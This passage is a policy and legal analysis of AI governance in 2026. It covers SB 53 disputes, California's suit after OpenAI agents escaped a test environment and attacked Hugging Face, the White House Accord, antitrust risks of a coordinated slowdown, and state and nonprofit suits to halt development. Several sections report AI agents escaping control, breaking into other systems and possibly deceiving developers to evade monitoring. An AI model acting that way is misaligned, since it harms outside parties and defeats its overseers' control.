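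Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It added that no company could provide the strongest security measures in Anthropic's old policy without government help. The race models use the same reasoning, and in them one lab's restraint does much less than a rule for all labs. The conclusion also suits Anthropic's financial interests, since the company has a great deal of revenue to lose from a pause.

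The change came soon after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic had already limited what the law could hold it to. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and said its older policy would remain voluntary. The duty to follow a published framework therefore applies most clearly to the compliance document. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and ordinary consumer-protection law still cover the voluntary policy.

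This separation is better evidence than any of the competitor clauses that legal force changes how developers make promises. A company with two documents can put what it is sure of doing in the binding one and its ambitions in the voluntary one. That may be the best available result for the public, since the alternative could be a single cautious document with no ambitions. But readers who mistake the voluntary policy for the binding one will think Anthropic has committed to more than it has.

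### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

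OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

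OpenAI also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that the company could not rule out this ability because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The dispute shows that unclear wording can help a developer, even if nobody at OpenAI left it unclear on purpose, but it may not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. If a judge ruled that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it didn't might reduce the penalty without removing it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 since.

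### California's suit over OpenAI's assurances

California has instead sued OpenAI over a later event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November. Its title page cites the state's nuisance law and Unfair Competition Law, which bans misleading business practices.

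The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to technical reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

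SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover such an attack. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody might fit neither category.

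The older consumer law could also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. California is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), so 400 violations would match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, counting about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a judge counted each misleading message that reached a Californian customer as a violation, OpenAI's assurances could cost it far more than a breach of its framework.

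Under this theory, OpenAI would have been legally safer if it had said less about its testing. But saying less also has drawbacks, because business customers want assurances before they let an agent into their systems. The suit also asks for a court order changing how OpenAI operates, which could slow the company down in a way a fine would not.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, with several investigations of AI developers under way, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting, according to Mint, but his company did not sign.

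The accord describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
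- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, saying that developers should have an outside assessor. SB 53 requires them only to describe how they use outside assessors. The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

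The accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements, though its text allows that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Gan expects the accord to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

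### Whether a broken pledge is deception

A pledge without penalties can still create legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and the law-firm article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis.

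The argument also applies to the 2026 accord, though more easily to some layers than to others. Whether a company has an independent board committee is a factual question. If a company told customers that it followed the accord but had never hired an outside auditor, the FTC would have a straightforward case. Whether internal controls are good enough, however, is a matter of judgment. The companies could also argue that the word "should" in the text describes an aim, and that few consumers chose a chatbot because of a document the president posted on social media. Businesses buying AI agents might care much more about the accord.

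Even a successful case would probably not bring a large fine at first, because the FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order against the company and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A broken safety promise could become expensive in the same way, though it might take years.

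The FTC is already investigating the industry. The news came one day after the accord was signed, and a spokesperson confirmed it, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) reports that the agency will look at unfair and deceptive practices by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and plans to demand documents and testimony from senior executives. The FTC took its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the accord cannot have prompted it. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

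The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan told the FTC to review earlier investigations and make sure they did not unduly burden innovation. But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency still pursues companies for false statements about what their AI products can do. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause.

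State attorneys general may be quicker to act. Most states have consumer protection laws much like the one the FTC enforces, and California's suit against OpenAI already treats safety assurances as potentially deceptive. A state could cite the accord as another such assurance without the president's approval. The signatories would then face a claim that Microsoft would not, because it did not sign. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which creates a separate risk under antitrust law.

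## The proposed slowdown of September 2026 and the antitrust suit

Under American antitrust law, Anthropic can delay its next model by six weeks on its own, but if it and OpenAI agree that each will delay by six weeks, they risk breaking the law that prohibits price fixing. Yet in models of AI races, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. This conflict reached court in September 2026, when the heads of four leading developers publicly backed a slower pace and, six days later, some of their customers sued the companies for conspiring.

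### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first prove an agreement between separate companies. The agreement doesn't have to be signed, but the companies must have committed to a common plan. Competitors that independently act alike have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that offered little beyond similar behaviour. Judges therefore look for further evidence of an agreement, such as conduct that would make no business sense for a company acting alone.

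That test is awkward for AI developers, who often argue that a company that slowed down alone would lose its position and achieve little. If several of them slowed down in the same month, a plaintiff could use that argument as evidence of an agreement. The developers could answer that an alarming incident gave each of them its own reason for caution.

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses between two tests. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. The court judges most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the antitrust scholar Nicholas Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because rivals would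 be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, that if a court took that view, safety arguments would probably not save the agreement.

Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing for work on price, and it argued that price competition would lead to poor designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition was bad in their field. The case for a joint AI slowdown resembles the engineers' argument because it rests on the claim that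 competition makes developers careless.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Developers could also present safety as part of product quality, since business customers want agents that stay under control. That argument works better for a shared safety test than for a limit on the speed of development, because a delay benefits customers only if it makes the product better.

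A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit receives treble damages (three times the actual loss) plus legal fees. If 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a jury found that a year-long joint slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. The subscribers could collect the full amount from any one of the companies, which would have no right to recover a share from the others.

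### The staff petition and Amodei's essay

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Felstead quotes its warning that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation needed.

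On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wrote that each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A little under half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Geoff Penington, who signed it at OpenAI, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

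The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would bind every company at once, with verification that each had slowed down. The petition itself carried little antitrust risk. Since a 1961 case about railways' campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition among them.

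Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He was not proposing to stop training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

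His plan had three steps:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step created the antitrust problem. Holland & Knight notes that the limits Amodei suggested could cover the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wrote that the government would not have to join the discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit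 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes a waiver for conversations as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such a discussion is risky even if no deal follows, because a plaintiff can use it to argue that later delays were part of a plan.

Amodei thought regulating all American frontier developers would be most effective, since it would also bind those that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

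### What Amodei's rivals agreed to

Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

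On 13 September Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting to give the public more confidence in its safety. He invited other companies to learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own, and hoped this would lead to shared standards. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, he saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver to talk about safety.

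OpenAI and Amodei may both have been right about the law, because they were describing different things. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, most of which need no waiver. Amodei also wanted the companies to consider limits on how fast they developed AI. None of the four leaders publicly named a maximum speed, a limit on computing power or a start date for a slowdown. The clearest commitment that Altman copied from Amodei was to admit evaluators, which each company can do alone.

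President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's opposition made a federal waiver unlikely from the start.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's xAI) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

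The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation.

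The plaintiffs also use the companies' remarks about antitrust law against them. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. But a company can reasonably ask for clarification before it acts, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would require government support. The plaintiffs' argument could discourage companies from asking publicly whether safety cooperation is legal.

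The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they cite no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Conceding that the concerns are sincere weakens the suit only slightly, because sincere concerns were no defense for the engineers' agreement in the 1978 case. The lack of internal evidence is a bigger problem, because the public statements are vague about what each company would do.

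A public offer can lead to an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court held that they had conspired, even without direct proof that they had talked to one another, because each joined the plan knowing that it needed the others. The *Buist* plaintiffs have the public invitation but much less evidence that anyone then carried out a common plan. When Altman said he agreed with Amodei, he may only have been agreeing with an opinion.

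The companies can also say they were taking part in a political debate. Amodei addressed much of his essay to governments, and the law allows competitors to ask for regulation together. That defence would be weaker if evidence emerged that the companies had also privately agreed to hold back products while they waited for a law.

The plaintiffs' account of consumer harm is weak. According to CBS News, they argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. But they sued only six days after Amodei's essay, which left little time for any product to be delayed. To win damages, they would have to show what the companies would have released without an agreement, when, and how much more it would have been worth to subscribers. They would also have to separate the effect of an agreement from delays each company chose on its own. Anthropic had another Mythos model available to some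 customers by the start of December, which makes a lasting loss harder to prove.

If the agreement were treated as illegal per se, the plaintiffs would not have to prove harm to the market as a whole, but they would still have to prove their own losses. Their request for an injunction is stronger in this respect because federal law allows a court to stop an antitrust violation that threatens a loss before the loss occurs, though they would still have to prove an agreement.

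The companies can take some encouragement from another subscriber suit, in which ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over a requirement that OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California dismissed the users' antitrust claim, although Microsoft failed to force them into private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case concerned a supplier's control over a partner, so it is only a loose guide to *Buist*, which concerns an alleged agreement between rivals. The court in *Buist* appears not to have ruled on the claims by early December.

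The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled safety. His clients object that the companies would be making the decision among themselves.

### Whether the companies slowed down together

There is no public evidence that the four companies adopted a joint limit on speed. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, but Amodei, in a post reproduced by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), described this as a step it took "on its own". OpenAI had also paused some of its training, but it did so after it lost control of agents in July.

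In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again called Anthropic's actions voluntary and unilateral. The company has begun working with outside evaluators. The White House Accord sets no speed limit. The companies may have made private commitments, since Lehane did not publicly describe everything they had discussed, but nobody has produced one.

Antitrust law may have helped prevent a joint limit, since Amodei said he needed government support for some forms of coordination, but it was not the only obstacle. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, yet no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Companies that distrust one another would have the same problem even without antitrust law.

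### Warnings, standards and speed limits

The legal risk depends heavily on what rivals do together. Telling one another about dangers is usually the safest form of cooperation. If OpenAI discovered that its agents could escape from a common type of test environment, it could warn Google and Anthropic without limiting what any of them sold. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Several experts cited the agencies' position in response to Amodei's request for a waiver.

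The antitrust risk comes from sharing more than the warning requires. A developer can describe a model's escape and how to prevent it without revealing when it will release its next model, what it will charge or how much computing power it plans to buy. An outside evaluator working at several companies would need similar limits on what it passed between them.

Caution about antitrust may already be making safety work less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw more attention from regulators. Testing a model before release could reveal a problem before the public used it, but would also give a competitor an early look at the model, which is why antitrust authorities might object.

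Standards carry more risk because they affect what companies can sell. Developers might agree, for example, that a model able to break into computer systems must pass a containment test before release. Courts usually assess private standards under the rule of reason. A good standard can help customers by making products safer and easier to compare, but companies can also write standards to exclude a competitor.

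*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how setting a safety standard can lead to antitrust liability. A manufacturer of plastic electrical conduit wanted a fire-safety association to approve its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited new members to vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity for packing the meeting. A jury had put the plastic manufacturer's loss at $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. AI developers would face less legal risk if independent experts wrote their safety test, small companies could afford it, and a model that passed could go on sale at once.

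An agreement on speed is much riskier, even when it looks like a safety standard. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for "coordinated pausing". A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop working on it and notify its rivals, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger. One company's failed test would therefore delay its rivals' products.

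Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be riskier, though easier to defend than a direct agreement among the companies. But the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

Musk's suggestion that companies keep working but hold back new capabilities could be even harder to defend if rivals adopted it together, because customers would lose access to products that already existed. Holding back capabilities would also do little about dangers inside the companies, such as the escape of OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release.

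Rivals have abused agreements about the pace of technology before. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a court order against such agreements. In that case, slowing innovation harmed public health. A court asked to approve an AI slowdown would need a way to tell whether the companies were delaying dangerous capabilities or merely avoiding the cost of competing.

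### The dispute over an exemption

The developers' best argument is that the antitrust rule blocks the kind of restraint most likely to work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry's leaders agreed that they might soon need to slow down but that none could risk doing it alone. Legislation would solve this problem, but developers fear it will come too late.

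FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued the opposing case on 15 September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. He said companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning building protection against competitors. A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described in September.

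Smaller rivals have reason to worry about who would write the limits. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules made "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint and adds that only rich companies could easily afford the proposed regulation. If the leading developers set a computing limit just above what they already used, for instance, they could stop a challenger from overtaking them while keeping their own products on sale.

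Amodei had answered the charge of protecting incumbents in August. He said Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties (Fortune (2026)). In a post reproduced by The Code, he said his preferred kind of pacing would limit only the very best models and would not restrict companies that were catching up.

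That would help Cohere narrow the gap, but it would not fully answer Ferguson. A follower could catch up with the leaders and then meet the same limit, while the leaders would no longer have to fear being overtaken by one another. They might also save billions of dollars on research and computing power. In Gan's model, the common rule that makes the race safer also maximises the labs' joint profit. A slowdown can therefore make people safer and still benefit the companies as a cartel would. The developers may be right about the danger, but their financial interest is a good reason not to let them set the terms alone.

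The administration's hostility matters because federal officials decide which agreements to investigate. In 2019, four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than Trump's first administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it in early 2020 without taking action. AI developers could face a similar inquiry even for cooperation that a court would eventually allow.

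### Ways to permit safety cooperation

Most antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption, but many still wanted official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that reduced competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case to argue that officials should not weigh safety against lost competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

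The Justice Department can respond to a specific plan with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It used this process in 2020 to let several drug companies share information about factories that could make Covid-19 antibody treatments, on condition that they did not discuss prices. AI developers could submit an equally detailed plan for sharing safety incidents. But a letter would not stop a private suit like *Buist*, or one by a state attorney general.

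Companies can also reduce their exposure by registering joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge that research under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Holland & Knight considers this partial protection. The law helps companies that do research together, which is different from agreeing to do less research.

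The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, offers much stronger protection, though the companies do not appear to have used it for a slowdown. One section gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose. A president who believed that uncontrolled AI threatened national defence could try this without a new statute, but Trump has rejected that view.

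| Option | Who must act | Effect on federal enforcement | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Show what officials are likely to challenge | No immunity |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | States its intentions on one plan | No immunity |
| Registered joint research | The companies | Rule of reason for the research covered | Actual damages instead of treble damages |
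| Defense Production Act agreement | President and attorney general | Defence for conduct under the agreement | Same defence |
| Speed limit in a statute | Congress and the president | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Same |

Guidance would be the easiest improvement. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on safety coordination. New guidelines could protect routine exchanges of warnings without approving a joint slowdown. A safe harbour, a rule that protects companies if they meet stated conditions, could go further if Congress made it bind private plaintiffs too. The conditions could include independent supervision,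 public records, an end date and a ban on discussing prices.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest way to achieve an actual pause. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. In June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

By late November Amodei was also concentrating on legislation. His second essay proposes required risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader duty to pace development. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Amodei presents these as minimum requirements. A statute could apply them to companies that had never agreed to slow down. It would also let Congress decide how much competition to give up for safety, a decision competitors may not make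 themselves under *Professional Engineers*.

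## Lawsuits that ask courts to halt AI development

Congress has set no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, so some plaintiffs have asked judges to impose one. Since September 2026, Florida and eight other states, along with a group of nonprofits, have sought injunctions to stop developers from building certain new models. No court appears to have granted such an injunction.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

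In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors later read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT, and on 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court in Highlands County, alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, was negligent, sold a defective product and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable threat to public health or safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

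In June Florida sought civil penalties and changes such as parental consent before OpenAI collected certain data from children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). On 28 September it went much further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI, while the case continued, from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The injunction would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from describing it as safe, accurate or reliable. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes the motion's claim that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

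A plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. Florida argues that under its consumer-protection law, the attorney general only has to establish a "clear legal right" to the order by showing that the state is likely to win (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). If the judge accepts this argument, Florida won't have to prove that OpenAI's next model would hurt anyone before the trial.

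Florida would still have to connect a ban on training new models to its legal claims. The motion cites OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and into an Australian government health portal, neither of which is in Florida. The deception claims avoid part of this problem, because the state can base them on what OpenAI told Floridians. But courts usually respond to a misleading statement about safety by ordering the company to stop making it, and a training ban goes well beyond that.

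Geography is a further obstacle, because the law Florida relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state" and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A judge could more easily bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until they have outside approval. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. But Florida has about 7% of the American population, so OpenAI could give up those customers for a while and keep training.

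OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court, finding that the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements. Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The state judge appears not to have decided it since.

### Eight states and self-improving models

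Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They accuse the company of breaking their consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Nebraska is also suing under its law on the design of online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

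Most of the allegations concern bad medical advice to users, encouragement of self-harm and help with planning violence. The states also cite the rogue agents as evidence that OpenAI tested its systems badly while telling the public otherwise. In its complaint, Idaho blames the company for lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack.

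Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

That last request would be hard to turn into an order. A company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what would violate it. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and "self-improving" is nearly as hard to define. An engineer might use a current model to write a small part of the software that trains the next one, or let a team of agents run the whole project. A judge would have to decide where between these two cases the ban begins. Eight judges might set different limits,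 and OpenAI, which builds its models for the whole country, would have to follow the strictest.

The request for changes to ChatGPT is easier to define, but OpenAI can say it has already made some. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, and the states' examples may all predate it. An injunction deals with future conduct, so the states will need evidence about the current product. They can cite an October finding by the watchdog group Common Sense Media that several of the new protections did not work as intended.

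A settlement looks more likely than a court-ordered halt. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle many states' claims over teenagers' use of social media. Florida and New Mexico refused to join, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. OpenAI could accept outside audits of its training in a similar deal, without anyone having to define human values. By early December no court appeared to have ruled on the substance of any of the eight suits.

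The states are also acting against the president's wishes. A December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. But an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's consumer-protection law, and Congress has not passed the standard. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states would not "hold our breath" waiting for it.

### The nonprofits' case against five developers

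On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They are not asking for damages.

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the California statute that the state itself used against OpenAI four days later. This law lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that some other law forbids. The nonprofits say five practices are unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

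- letting AI systems design their own successors
- building artificial general intelligence, or AI that far surpasses people
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that can slip out of their developers' control

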